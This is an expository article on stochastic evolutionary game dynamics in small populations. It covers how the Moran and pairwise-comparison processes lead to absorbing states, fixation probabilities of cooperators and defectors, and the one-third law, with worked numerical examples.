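# How Chance Ends Cooperation or Defection in Small Evolving Populations: Absorbing States, Fixation and the Loss of Coexistence

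## Cooperation games in a population of finite size

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviours spread through a population when an individual's success depends on what others do. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in the 1970s. They kept the payoff tables of classical game theory but dropped its assumption that players reason about one another. Each individual has a strategy, its payoff determines how many offspring it leaves, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) applies the same mathematics to culture, where individuals imitate those who do well instead of inheriting a strategy from a parent.

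In a cooperation game, a cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to benefit others, while a defector takes the benefit and gives up nothing. Theorists traditionally model the two types in an infinitely large population, where chance effects average out. Real populations are finite, and in a small one a few chance deaths can remove the last cooperator or the last defector. If strategies spread only by copying, the lost strategy never returns, because nobody is left to copy it from. The population has then entered an absorbing state, which it cannot leave, and the surviving strategy has reached fixation. Which strategy survives, and how long this takes, depends on the game, the population size and how strongly payoffs affect reproduction.

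### Four games from one table

Two individuals meet, and each is either a cooperator (C) or a defector (D). Four numbers describe everything that can happen to them:

| | meets C | meets D |
|---|---|---|
| C receives | $R$ (reward) | $S$ (sucker's payoff) |
| D receives | $T$ (temptation) | $P$ (punishment) |

The best-known cooperation game is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which the police ask two robbers to incriminate each other. Its simplest form is the donation game. A cooperator gives its partner a benefit $b$ at a cost $c$ to itself, with $b > c$, and a defector gives nothing. The payoffs are therefore $R = b-c$, $S = -c$, $T = b$ and $P = 0$. Whatever its partner does, a player earns exactly $c$ more by defecting than by cooperating. But if both defect, each earns nothing instead of the $b-c$ it would have earned if both had cooperated.

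In the snowdrift game, also called hawk-dove in biology and chicken elsewhere, a pile of snow blocks two drivers. Getting home is worth $b$ to each, and clearing the road costs $c$. If both shovel, they split the work and each earns $b - c/2$. If only one shovels, the shoveller earns $b - c$ and the other earns $b$. If neither does, both earn nothing. When $c < b$, each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. When $b < c < 2b$, a lone shoveller earns less than if neither driver shovelled, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, as *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes. McLoone, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Stochasticity, Selection, and the Evolution of Cooperation in a Two-Level Moran Model*, connect the snowdrift game to collective defence and resource extraction among microorganisms, and to contests between animals.

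In the stag hunt, each player does best by doing the same as their partner. Two hunters can catch a stag together and either can catch a hare alone, but one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. In the remaining case, cooperation gives the higher payoff whether the partner cooperates or defects. Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey (2009), in *The edge of neutral evolution in social dilemmas*, call this by-product mutualism, while *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) calls it the harmony game.

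Cremer and colleagues sort all four games by the signs of two differences. $T-R$ is what an individual gains by defecting against a cooperator. $S-P$ is what it gains by cooperating against a defector. The example payoffs below use only the numbers 1 to 4, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) rearranged to produce the three dilemmas in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. The harmony row follows the same pattern.

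| Game | $T-R$ | $S-P$ | Example $(T, R, S, P)$ | Outcome in an infinite population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | positive | negative | 4, 3, 1, 2 | only defectors |
| Snowdrift | positive | positive | 4, 3, 2, 1 | stable mixture |
| Stag hunt | negative | negative | 3, 4, 1, 2 | all of one type, depending on the start |
| By-product mutualism | negative | positive | 2, 4, 3, 1 | only cooperators |

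The names of these games vary between fields. Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, for instance, call snowdrift an "anti-coordination" game and the stag hunt a "coordination" game. The signs of the two payoff differences are also not enough to identify a prisoner's dilemma, which requires $R > P$ as well. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) lists a game called deadlock, with $T > P > R > S$, that has the same signs. Defectors win there too, but the population is no worse off, because mutual defection gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation.

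### What happens when the population is infinite

Let $x$ be the fraction of cooperators in a very large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. The replicator equation sets the growth rate of each strategy equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. For two strategies it reduces to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,\big[(S-P)(1-x) - (T-R)\,x\big].$$

The term in brackets is the payoff advantage of cooperators. A cooperator earns $S-P$ more than a defector would when it meets a defector, which happens in a fraction $1-x$ of its encounters, and $T-R$ less when it meets another cooperator, which happens in the remaining fraction $x$. Because of the factor $x(1-x)$, the population's composition changes slowly when either type is rare and stops changing when one is absent.

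In the donation game, $T-R$ and $P-S$ both equal $c$, so the equation becomes $dx/dt = -c\,x(1-x)$, and cooperators decline from any starting mix of the two strategies. The benefit $b$ drops out because cooperators and defectors in a well-mixed population are equally likely to receive it, so its size doesn't affect which strategy wins. In by-product mutualism, cooperators increase from any starting mix.

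When the two differences have the same sign, the bracket is zero at an intermediate mixture,

$$x^* = \frac{S-P}{(S-P)+(T-R)}.$$

In the snowdrift game this coexistence point is stable, because cooperators earn more than defectors when their share is below $x^*$ and less when it is above. With the drivers' payoffs, $x^* = (b-c)/(b-c/2)$, so if shovelling costs a quarter of the benefit, about 86% of an infinite population ends up cooperating. In the stag hunt $x^*$ is unstable, so a population goes to full cooperation if it starts above $x^*$ and to full defection if it starts below.

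If $T=R$ and $S=P$, the proportions of cooperators and defectors stay constant under the replicator equation. This neutral case is of little interest there, but in a finite population it is the baseline for measuring selection.

### One birth and one death at a time

Now let the population have $N$ members, $j$ of them cooperators. An individual does not play against itself, so the average payoffs are

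$$\pi_C = \frac{(j-1)R + (N-j)S}{N-1}, \qquad \pi_D = \frac{jT + (N-j-1)P}{N-1}.$$

Payoff $\pi$ affects reproduction through fitness, $f = 1 - w + w\pi$, where $w$ is the selection intensity. At $w=0$ everyone has fitness 1 regardless of payoff, and at $w=1$ fitness equals payoff. Many results assume a small $w$, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco defend on the grounds that most evolutionary changes affect fitness only slightly. Cremer and colleagues get a similar effect by setting fitness to 1 plus the payoff and keeping the payoffs small.

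Fitness must stay positive, which limits $w$ in games with negative payoffs, such as the donation game. A modeller can add a constant to every payoff or, as Traulsen and Hauert suggest, define fitness as $e^{w\pi}$.

The standard rule for who reproduces comes from the statistician Patrick Moran, who published it in 1958 for genes of fixed fitness. Theorists carried it over to games, where fitness changes with the composition of the population, only in the 2000s. One step of the Moran process runs as follows:

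1. Choose one individual to reproduce, with probability proportional to its fitness.
2. Let it produce one identical offspring.
3. Remove a member of the population at random, regardless of fitness, and put the offspring in its place.

The population size never changes, and the number of cooperators can change by at most one. It rises if a cooperator reproduces and a defector dies, and falls in the opposite case:

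$$T^+ = \frac{j f_C}{j f_C + (N-j) f_D}\cdot\frac{N-j}{N}, \qquad T^- = \frac{(N-j) f_D}{j f_C + (N-j) f_D}\cdot\frac{j}{N}.$$

With the remaining probability, the newborn and the dead individual are of the same type and the count does not change. The ratio of the two probabilities is $T^+/T^- = f_C/f_D$, so selection in this model only biases the direction of the next change. At $j=0$ and $j=N$ both probabilities are zero and the process stops. Every finite population following these rules eventually reaches one of these two states.

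Many works use a different rule, which suits imitation better. In the Fermi process, or pairwise comparison, two individuals meet at random, and one of them adopts the other's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-w(\pi_{\text{model}}-\pi_{\text{focal}})}},$$

where the focal individual is the one that may switch and the model is the one it may copy. Someone doing badly usually copies someone doing well, but the reverse also happens. The ratio of the two transition probabilities is now exponential in the fitness difference:

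$$\frac{T^+}{T^-} = e^{\,w(\pi_C-\pi_D)}.$$

This makes the formulas much easier to handle. It also lets $w$ take any positive value. In the limit of large $w$, the better strategy is always the one to spread, however small its advantage. The Moran process with $f = 1-w+w\pi$ cannot reach this limit because $w$ cannot exceed 1. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) shows that both rules give the same chances of takeover when selection is weak. The Fermi rule is slower, though. Without selection, an encounter between unlike individuals leads to a switch only half the time, so fixation takes about twice as many steps as in the Moran process.

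### How chance shrinks with population size

The random part of this process is drift, or demographic noise, and it is easiest to see with selection switched off. Set $w=0$ and let $x=j/N$. In a single Moran step $x$ goes up by $1/N$ with probability $x(1-x)$ and down by $1/N$ with the same probability. The expected change is zero, and its variance is $2x(1-x)/N^2$. After $N$ steps, roughly one generation, the variances have added up to about $2x(1-x)/N$, and the typical size of the random change is the square root of that,

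$$\sqrt{\frac{2x(1-x)}{N}}.$$

Fluctuations in the frequency of cooperators therefore shrink as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Starting from half cooperators, one generation of pure chance typically shifts their share by about 20 percentage points in a population of 10, 2 points in a population of 1,000, and 0.2 points in a population of 100,000.

With selection switched back on, Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, derived an equation for large $N$ that contains both forces:

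$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \underbrace{T^+ - T^-}_{\text{selection}} \; + \; \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{T^+ + T^-}{N}}}_{\text{drift}}\;\xi ,$$

where $\xi$ is random noise with no memory. (Physicists use the word "drift" for the selection term, which causes a fair amount of confusion.) As $N$ grows the noise term disappears and a deterministic equation remains. With pairwise comparison and a switching probability linear in the payoff difference, this is the replicator equation with a rescaled clock. The Moran process gives an "adjusted" version that also divides the speed of change by average fitness. For the two-strategy games here the end points are the same and only the pace differs.

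Traulsen and colleagues checked this convergence on a prisoner's dilemma with $b=1$, $c=0.5$ and strong selection, $w=0.9$, averaging a million simulated runs. As they increased the population size, both the variance between runs and the gap between the average run and the deterministic curve fell as $1/N$. The standard deviation between runs therefore fell as $1/\sqrt{N}$, as in the calculation without selection.

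### A snowdrift population of ten

That convergence justifies using the replicator equation for large populations over a limited time, but in a small population the equation can give the wrong answer. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a study of where the replicator equation fails, gives the example of a snowdrift game with $T=1.8$, $R=1$, $S=0.2$ and $P=0.01$. An infinite population settles at 19% cooperators, but a finite population of any size almost always ends with only defectors, unless it starts very close to full cooperation. A large population may take an extremely long time to reach that state. For ten individuals, five of them initially cooperators, the Moran probabilities at $w=1$ give a 95% chance of ending with only defectors and a 5% chance of ending with only cooperators.

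Bad luck accounts for only part of this. Suppose a single cooperator remains among the ten. It meets nine defectors and earns $9 \times 0.2 = 1.8$, while each defector meets the cooperator and eight other defectors and earns $1.8 + 8 \times 0.01 = 1.88$. The defectors are ahead, although the replicator equation predicts an advantage for the cooperator because 10% is below the coexistence point. The defectors' lead is larger in every other mixture. Because no individual plays against itself, a cooperator always has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector does. This difference is negligible in a population of thousands but large enough in a population of ten to eliminate the coexistence point.

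Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, give an example with payoffs $T=2$, $R=1.9$, $S=1.1$ and $P=1$, for which the coexistence point in an infinite population is exactly one half. In a finite population, the two types earn the same payoff when there are $N/2 - 4.5$ cooperators. That is 495.5, almost half, in a population of 1,000, but only 0.5 in a population of ten. In populations of ten or fewer, defectors therefore have the higher fitness at every mix of the two types. Their advantage is small. With five cooperators among ten and $w=1$, the number of cooperators rises in the next step with probability 0.242 and falls with probability 0.258, and the population eventually becomes all defectors in about 58% of cases.

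## Absorbing states: why every mixture must end

The snowdrift populations of ten in the examples above always end with a single strategy. So does every other finite population in which strategies spread only by copying, almost regardless of the payoffs. This follows from the theory of Markov chains, random processes whose next step depends only on the present state. The Moran process is a Markov chain whose state is the number of cooperators, $j$.

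A Markov chain is absorbing if it has at least one absorbing state and can reach one from every other state, though not necessarily in one step. All its other states are transient, which means the process visits each of them only a finite number of times.

### Two states with no exit

The formulas for $T^+$ and $T^-$ share the factor $j(N-j)$, the number of ways to pair a cooperator with a defector. As *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) points out for genes of fixed fitness, this factor makes both $T^+$ and $T^-$ zero at $j=0$ and $j=N$. The composition can change only when an individual of one type reproduces and one of the other type dies. When no cooperators remain, births and deaths continue, but another defector replaces each one that dies.

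Copying cannot bring cooperators back once they are all gone, however well one would do. In an all-defector snowdrift population, a lone cooperator would usually earn more than anyone else, but there is no cooperator to copy. Traulsen and Hauert call copying rules of this kind "non-innovative".

To calculate with such a chain, list the $N-1$ mixed states first and the two ends last. The table of one-step probabilities then has the form

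$$M = \begin{pmatrix} Q & A \\ 0 & I \end{pmatrix}.$$

The block $Q$ holds the chances of going from one mixed state to another, and $A$ holds the chances of going from a mixed state to an end. The identity matrix $I$ is there because each end leads only to itself. The power $Q^k$ gives the chances of moving between mixed states in exactly $k$ steps, so the sum of all the powers gives the expected number of steps that the process spends in each mixed state:

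$$F = I + Q + Q^2 + \dots = (I-Q)^{-1}.$$

This is the fundamental matrix. Textbooks usually call it $N$, but here $N$ is the population size. The sum of row $i$ is the absorption time from $i$ cooperators, and the product $FA$ gives the chance of finishing at each end. These results require $I-Q$ to have an inverse. *Structural symmetry in evolutionary games* (2015) explains that it does because the mixed states are transient.

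### Why absorption is certain

Three facts about the Moran process together make it certain that a mixture ends:

1. The population has finitely many states, $N+1$ of them if only the number of cooperators matters.
2. From every mixed state there is a path to an end. If there are $j$ cooperators, $j$ losses in a row remove them all, and each loss has a positive probability.
3. Once at an end, the population cannot return to a mixture.

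We can divide time into blocks of $N-1$ steps, each long enough that any mixed population can reach an end. Because a path exists from every mixture, each has a positive chance of reaching an end within one block. There are finitely many mixtures, so the smallest of these chances, $\varepsilon$, is also positive. A population that is mixed at the start of a block is therefore still mixed at its end with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$. After $k$ blocks, this probability is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. It also follows that the mean absorption time is at most $(N-1)/\varepsilon$ steps.

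An endless run is conceivable, such as one that alternates forever between five and six cooperators, but all endless runs together have probability zero.

The path to an end can be very unlikely. Take ten individuals playing the snowdrift game with $T=4$, $R=3$, $S=2$, $P=1$ and $w=1$. Both types earn the same when there are four cooperators, and selection pushes the population back towards four from either side. The probability of losing four cooperators in a row from there is $0.24 \times 0.203 \times 0.152 \times 0.086$, or about 1 in 1,600. But this run of losses can start each time the population returns to four, and the population can also reach an end by less direct routes. *Discrete versus continuous models in evolutionary dynamics* also concludes that one type takes over with probability 1 in the hawk-dove game.

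Selection can keep a mixed population from ever reaching an absorbing state only if the worse strategy has no chance of spreading. This is the case under the Fermi rule when $w$ is infinite, and a snowdrift population with a coexistence point then moves back and forth around that point forever. With any finite $w$, the worse strategy sometimes spreads, so the population can still reach all cooperators or all defectors.

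Under some other rules, a mixture can end in far fewer steps. In the Wright–Fisher process, which Traulsen and Hauert also describe, a random sample from a large pool of offspring replaces the whole population each generation, so a mixture can end in a single generation. With ten individuals, five of them cooperators, and no selection, this happens with probability $2 \times (1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 512.

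The argument also covers populations in which not everyone meets everyone else. A model must then track which individuals cooperate, not just how many, but $N$ individuals with two strategies still have only $2^N$ possible arrangements. *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (Allen and McAvoy, 2018) covers a very broad class of such models, including ones with sexual reproduction. Its "Fixation Axiom" requires at least one place in the population from which a gene can eventually spread to all the others. The axiom allows for individuals that cannot pass on their genes, such as sterile worker insects, but excludes a population split between two islands with no migration, because one island could stay all cooperators and the other all defectors indefinitely. If the axiom holds, the population size is fixed and there is no mutation, the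 population is certain to end with one type.

### Four individuals worked in full

A population of four is the smallest that shows everything of interest. Without selection, the Moran process picks one of the four at random to reproduce and one at random to die. If there is one cooperator, the number of cooperators rises to two when the cooperator reproduces (probability 1/4) and a defector dies (probability 3/4), so the probability of this change is 3/16. The other transition probabilities are calculated the same way.

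| Cooperators now | One fewer | No change | One more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/16 | 10/16 | 3/16 |
| 2 | 4/16 | 8/16 | 4/16 |
| 3 | 3/16 | 10/16 | 3/16 |

Leaving out the moves to 0 and 4 gives $Q$, and inverting $I-Q$ gives the fundamental matrix:

$$Q = \frac{1}{16}\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 8 & 4 \\ 0 & 3 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 4/3 \\ 8/3 & 4 & 8/3 \\ 4/3 & 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

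The top row of $F$ describes a population that starts with one cooperator. On average it spends 4 steps with one cooperator, 2 steps with two and $1\tfrac13$ steps with three, so the mean absorption time is $7\tfrac13$ steps. The middle row gives a mean of $9\tfrac13$ steps for a population that starts with two cooperators.

The same row gives the chance of takeover. Cooperators can complete a takeover only when there are three of them, and each step spent in that state has a 3/16 chance of completing it. The fixation probability of a single cooperator is therefore $\tfrac43 \times \tfrac{3}{16} = \tfrac14$, and defectors take over with probability $4 \times \tfrac{3}{16} = \tfrac34$. Starting from two cooperators, each side takes over half the time.

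A quicker way to get the 1/4 is to use the expected number of cooperators. Without selection, this number never changes, so it is still one when the process ends. The actual number is then either four or zero, so it must be four in a quarter of cases for the average to be one. This argument relies on the process being certain to end.

*Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* gives the neutral absorption time from one cooperator as $N(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N-1})$ for any population size $N$, which for $N=4$ is again $7\tfrac13$ steps. It also gives the mean time for runs in which the single cooperator takes over as $N(N-1)$, here 12 steps. Since all runs together average $7\tfrac13$ steps, those in which the cooperators die out must average $5\tfrac79$.

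Individual populations vary widely around these means. Starting from two cooperators, just over half of populations have reached an absorbing state by the seventh step, but 8% are still mixed after 20 steps and 0.15% after 50. The block argument gives a much looser bound. Populations with two cooperators are the least likely to reach an absorbing state within two steps, with a chance of 3/32, so the argument guarantees only that at most 8.5% of populations are still mixed after 50 steps.

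### How a lost strategy can come back

With mutation, the third fact above, that there is no return, no longer holds. Suppose each newborn mutates with probability 0.001 and is then equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector, whatever its parent was. An all-defector population then produces a cooperator once in 2,000 steps on average. Mixtures still end, but the lost strategy can always reappear. Allen and McAvoy call the resulting chain ergodic, meaning that it keeps returning to every state and that the share of time it spends in each settles to a fixed value that does not depend on the start. When mutation is rare, the chain spends nearly all its time in the two one-strategy states, in proportions that depend on the fixation probabilities, and the absorbing chain is still a good description of what happens between mutations.

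Immigration has a similar effect, but it depends on who arrives. If newcomers may be of either type, neither the all-cooperator nor the all-defector state is absorbing. If all newcomers are defectors, only the all-defector state is absorbing, so cooperation is certain to disappear.

People can also think of a strategy that nobody around them is using. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) compares four rules for changing strategy. The Moran and Fermi rules rely on copying and give absorbing chains. Under the "introspection" rule, a player compares its payoff with what another strategy would have earned it. Under the "aspiration" rule, it compares its payoff with a target level. These two rules don't rely on copying, and both give ergodic chains even without mutation.

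If players always choose the best reply to the current population instead of copying others, whether all-defection is absorbing depends on the game. In the snowdrift game, the best reply to all-defection is to cooperate, so cooperation returns at once. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply is to defect, so all-defection remains absorbing even though players are free to try something else. The proof that absorption is certain therefore relies on copying, and applying it to human behaviour assumes that people rarely experiment.

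### Individuals who never switch

Zealots are individuals who keep one strategy whatever it earns them. Nakajima and Masuda (2019), in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*, added zealous cooperators to a Moran process. If all the ordinary players defect, one of them can still copy a zealot, so full cooperation is the only absorbing state. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, a single zealot makes this outcome certain.

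Reaching an absorbing state can take a long time. Suppose one zealot faces three ordinary players, who all start as defectors, in a prisoner's dilemma with $T=4$, $R=3$, $S=1$, $P=2$ and $w=1$. Defectors earn more than cooperators in every mixture, yet Nakajima and Masuda's formula gives a mean of about 43 steps until everyone cooperates. With nine ordinary players, the mean is about 1,050 steps.

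In large populations with a fixed ratio of zealots to ordinary players, the time to full cooperation grows either like $N\ln N$, so that cooperation takes over quickly, or like $\sqrt{N}\,e^{\gamma N}$ with some positive $\gamma$, which soon exceeds any realistic waiting time. In a simplified prisoner's dilemma with $R=1$, $S=P=0$ and $w=1$, the boundary between the two cases is $T = 1+m$, where $T$ is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and $m$ is the number of zealots per ordinary player. If $T = 1.2$, the process is fast only when there is more than one zealot for every five ordinary players.

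If there are zealots on both sides, no absorbing state is left. Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) note in *Breaking co-existence* that the other individuals may still agree for a while, but any of them can then copy a zealot of the opposite type. One zealot of each type is therefore enough to keep a population of any size from ever settling on one strategy.

### Populations that change size

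The proof also requires a finite number of states, and a population that can grow without limit has infinitely many. Suppose every individual, whatever its type, reproduces at twice the rate at which it dies. The line of descendants from one individual then has a 1/2 chance of dying out. If one cooperator and one defector start independent lines, both lines survive for ever with probability 1/4. As the lines grow, the chance of losing either one falls so fast that the total chance of loss over all time stays below 1.

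Real populations can't grow forever because they run out of food or space. But when a population's size varies, describing it takes two numbers, one for cooperators and one for defectors. All-defection is then a set of states, since the number of defectors can keep changing after the last cooperator has died. The population can't return to a mixture from any of these states, so the loss of cooperation is still permanent. The empty population is a separate absorbing state, which the Moran process can never reach because a birth accompanies every death.

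### Absorbing does not mean stable

An absorbing state is one that the process cannot leave once it gets there. This definition does not refer to payoffs, unlike most of game theory's other terms for a lasting state. In a Nash equilibrium, no individual could gain by changing strategy alone. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when almost everyone uses it, a small fraction of mutants does worse. A fixed point of the replicator equation is stable if selection brings the population back after a small disturbance.

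The four games show how much these ideas differ. The middle columns below are for an infinite population. The Nash equilibria are those in which all players use the same strategy or the same random mix of the two strategies.

| Game | Stable under selection | Nash equilibrium | Absorbing in a finite population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | all defectors | all defectors | both one-strategy states |
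| Snowdrift | the mixture $x^*$ | the mixture $x^*$ | both one-strategy states |
| Stag hunt | both one-strategy states | both one-strategy states and $x^*$ | both one-strategy states |
| By-product mutualism | all cooperators | all cooperators | both one-strategy states |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperator population is absorbing even though a single defector, if one appeared, would earn more than everyone else. Even in the snowdrift game, where selection pushes the population towards a mixture and away from either type taking over, the population eventually becomes all cooperators or all defectors. In the ten-player snowdrift game above, a population that starts with four cooperators, where both types earn the same, ends with only defectors in 64% of cases and only cooperators in 36%.

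*Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009) argues that random finite populations do not have fixed points in the usual sense. At the coexistence point, the number of cooperators is as likely to rise as to fall, but it still changes.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable in an infinite population if a few mutants do worse than the rest, but in a finite population a mutant that does worse can still take over by luck. Martin Nowak and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter definition for finite populations, which also requires selection to make a mutant's takeover less likely than it would be by chance alone. The two definitions can give different answers for the same game. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* (Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof, 2006) traced the difference to the product of population size and selection intensity, $Nw$. The traditional definition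 gives the right answer when $Nw$ is much larger than 1, and the finite-population definition does when $Nw$ is much smaller than 1.

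## Fixation probability: which strategy takes over

A mixed population is certain to end with one strategy, but the payoffs influence which one. A strategy's fixation probability is its chance of taking over, usually starting from a single mutant. Here, $\rho_C$ is the fixation probability of one cooperator among $N-1$ defectors, and $\rho_D$ is that of one defector among $N-1$ cooperators.

### The formula

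Let $\phi_j$ be the probability that cooperators take over when there are $j$ of them. At the two ends, $\phi_0=0$ and $\phi_N=1$. In between, the next step may add a cooperator, which raises the chance of takeover, or remove one, which lowers it. On average the two effects must cancel, because $\phi_j$ already takes account of everything that may happen next:

$$T^+_j\,(\phi_{j+1}-\phi_j) = T^-_j\,(\phi_j-\phi_{j-1}).$$

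Dividing by $T^+_j$ gives

$$\phi_{j+1}-\phi_j = \gamma_j\,(\phi_j-\phi_{j-1}), \qquad \gamma_j = \frac{T^-_j}{T^+_j}.$$

Each extra cooperator therefore raises the chance of takeover by $\gamma_j$ times as much as the one before it did. The first increase is $\phi_1$, the next is $\gamma_1\phi_1$, then $\gamma_1\gamma_2\phi_1$, and so on. All $N$ increases must add up to 1, because the chance goes from 0 to 1 over the whole range. Dividing by $\phi_1$, which is $\rho_C$, gives the formula that Traulsen and Hauert derive in this way:

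$$\frac{1}{\rho_C} = 1+\gamma_1+\gamma_1\gamma_2+\dots+\gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_{N-1}.$$

This is exact for any process that changes the number of cooperators by at most one at a time. Steps that leave the number unchanged don't affect the fixation probability, so a slow process and a fast one with the same $\gamma_j$ have the same fixation probability. In the Moran process, $\gamma_j$ is $f_D/f_C$.

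Without selection every $\gamma_j$ is 1, the sum is $N$, and $\rho_C=1/N$. With $i$ cooperators at the start the chance is $i/N$.

The last of the $N$ increases, $\phi_N-\phi_{N-1}$, is the probability that $N-1$ cooperators fail to eliminate a single defector. That is $\rho_D$, so

$$\frac{\rho_D}{\rho_C} = \prod_{j=1}^{N-1}\gamma_j .$$

### One cooperator among nine defectors

Take the donation game with $b=3$ and $c=1$, in a population of ten with $w=0.01$. A cooperator pays $c$. It also has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector has, which costs it a further $b/(N-1)$ on average. Its payoff disadvantage is therefore

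$$\pi_D-\pi_C = c+\frac{b}{N-1},$$

whatever the mixture. In an infinite population this is 1, and in a population of ten it is $4/3$. With only two individuals it is $b+c=4$, since one of them pays the cost and the other gets the whole benefit. A small population thus adds to the systematic disadvantage of cooperators as well as to the noise.

When $w$ is small, each $\gamma_j$ is about $1+w\,(c+b/(N-1))$. Putting this into the formula and keeping only terms proportional to $w$ gives

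$$\rho_C \approx \frac1N - \frac{w\,[c(N-1)+b]}{2N} = 0.1-0.006 = 0.094,$$

and $\rho_D\approx 0.106$ by the same calculation with the sign reversed. The approximation is good here. In the Moran process the exact values of $\gamma_j$ fall from 1.0136 with one cooperator to 1.0132 with nine, the sum for $1/\rho_C$ is 10.63, and the results are $\rho_C=0.0941$ and $\rho_D=0.1061$.

So in a thousand such populations, a lone cooperator takes over in about 94 and a lone defector in about 106, compared with 100 for a strategy with no effect on fitness. The direct cost $c$ accounts for 4.5 of the six takeovers that cooperators lose to selection, and the $b/(N-1)$ term accounts for the other 1.5.

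Stronger selection changes this quickly. Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Pairwise Comparison and Selection Temperature in Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, give a closed formula for the Fermi process that covers any selection intensity. In the donation game, with $d=c+b/(N-1)$, it becomes

$$\rho_C=\frac{e^{wd}-1}{e^{wdN}-1}.$$

At $w=0.01$ this again gives 0.094. At $w=1$ a lone cooperator among nine defectors has a chance of about 1 in 220,000.

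### Three meanings of "selection favours cooperation"

The phrase turns up in the literature with at least three different meanings:

- A lone cooperator takes over more often than a neutral mutant would, $\rho_C>1/N$.
- A lone cooperator takes over more often than a lone defector does, $\rho_C>\rho_D$.
- A population of cooperators is evolutionarily stable for its size.

The last is the stricter definition for finite populations mentioned above, from *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004). Cooperation meets this definition if a lone defector among cooperators earns less than they do, so that selection opposes invasion, and if $\rho_D<1/N$, so that selection opposes replacement.

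In the donation game, defectors earn more than cooperators by the same amount in every mixture, so cooperation fails under all three meanings at every population size. The meanings can give different results when the payoff difference depends on the number of cooperators.

For the ten-player snowdrift game of the previous section, with $T=4$, $R=3$, $S=2$, $P=1$ and $w=1$, the formula gives $\rho_C=0.135$ and $\rho_D=0.187$. Both exceed the neutral value $1/N=0.1$ because selection helps whichever type is rare, so neither strategy is evolutionarily stable. Comparing $\rho_C$ with $1/N$ suggests that selection favours cooperation, but comparing it with $\rho_D$ suggests the opposite.

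Taylor and colleagues give an example with the reverse pattern, a by-product mutualism with $R=3.1$, $S=1.02$, $T=3$ and $P=1$. In an infinite population cooperators are ahead in every mixture. With $w=1$ the finite population looks like this:

| Population size | Lone cooperator's fitness | Lone defector's fitness | $\rho_C$ | $\rho_D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 21 | lower than residents' | higher | below $1/N$ | above $1/N$ |
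| 22 to 30 | lower | lower | below | above |
| 31 to 50 | lower | lower | below | below |
| 51 to 101 | lower | lower | above | below |
| 102 or more | higher | lower | above | below |

In a population of 40, cooperation is evolutionarily stable, yet $\rho_C$ is below $1/N$. Defection is also stable at this size, so selection favors whichever strategy is already established. In a population of 60, a lone cooperator is at a disadvantage but still takes over more often than a neutral mutant would, because its descendants gain an advantage if they survive the early stages by chance. In a population of 20, every test in the table favors defectors, even though the replicator equation favors cooperators in the same game.

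### The one-third law

Weak selection makes these differences much easier to see. Write $\Delta_j=\pi_C-\pi_D$ for the cooperators' payoff advantage when there are $j$ of them. With small $w$, $\gamma_j\approx 1-w\Delta_j$, and the fixation formula becomes

$$\rho_C \approx \frac1N+\frac{w}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}(N-j)\,\Delta_j .$$

The sum covers the cooperators' advantage in every mixture, giving more weight to mixtures with few cooperators. The weights $N-j$ reflect how often the population's composition changes from each mixture when there is no selection. In the earlier example of a population of four, starting with one cooperator, the composition changes on average 1.5 times from the mixture with one cooperator, 1 time from the mixture with two and 0.5 times from the mixture with three, which is the same 3 to 2 to 1 ratio as the weights.

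Because $\Delta_j$ is linear in $j$, its weighted average equals its value at the weighted average of $j$, which is $(N+1)/3$. So $\rho_C$ exceeds $1/N$ exactly when cooperators would earn more than defectors in a population with $(N+1)/3$ cooperators (not necessarily a whole number). When $N$ is large, this is about a third of the population.

In the stag hunt, cooperators are ahead only above the unstable point $x^*$. A lone cooperator therefore does better than a neutral mutant if

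$$x^*<\frac13 .$$

Nowak and colleagues first stated this result, the one-third law. Traulsen and Hauert explain it by noting that, on average over the course of an invasion, an invader has a third of its interactions with its own type and two thirds with the other.

In the snowdrift game, cooperators do better than defectors when their frequency is below $x^*$, so the condition reverses to $x^*>1/3$. Traulsen and Hauert's review puts this threshold at two thirds, but the inequality they derive, which covers both games, gives one third.

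For the test $\rho_C>\rho_D$, all mixtures count equally, so the average mixture has $N/2$ cooperators. For $\rho_D<1/N$, mixtures with few defectors count more.

| Test | Cooperators must earn more than defectors when they number |
|---|---|
| a lone cooperator can invade | $1$ |
| $\rho_C>1/N$ | $(N+1)/3$ |
| $\rho_C>\rho_D$ | $N/2$ |
| $\rho_D<1/N$ | $(2N-1)/3$ |
| a lone defector cannot invade | $N-1$ |

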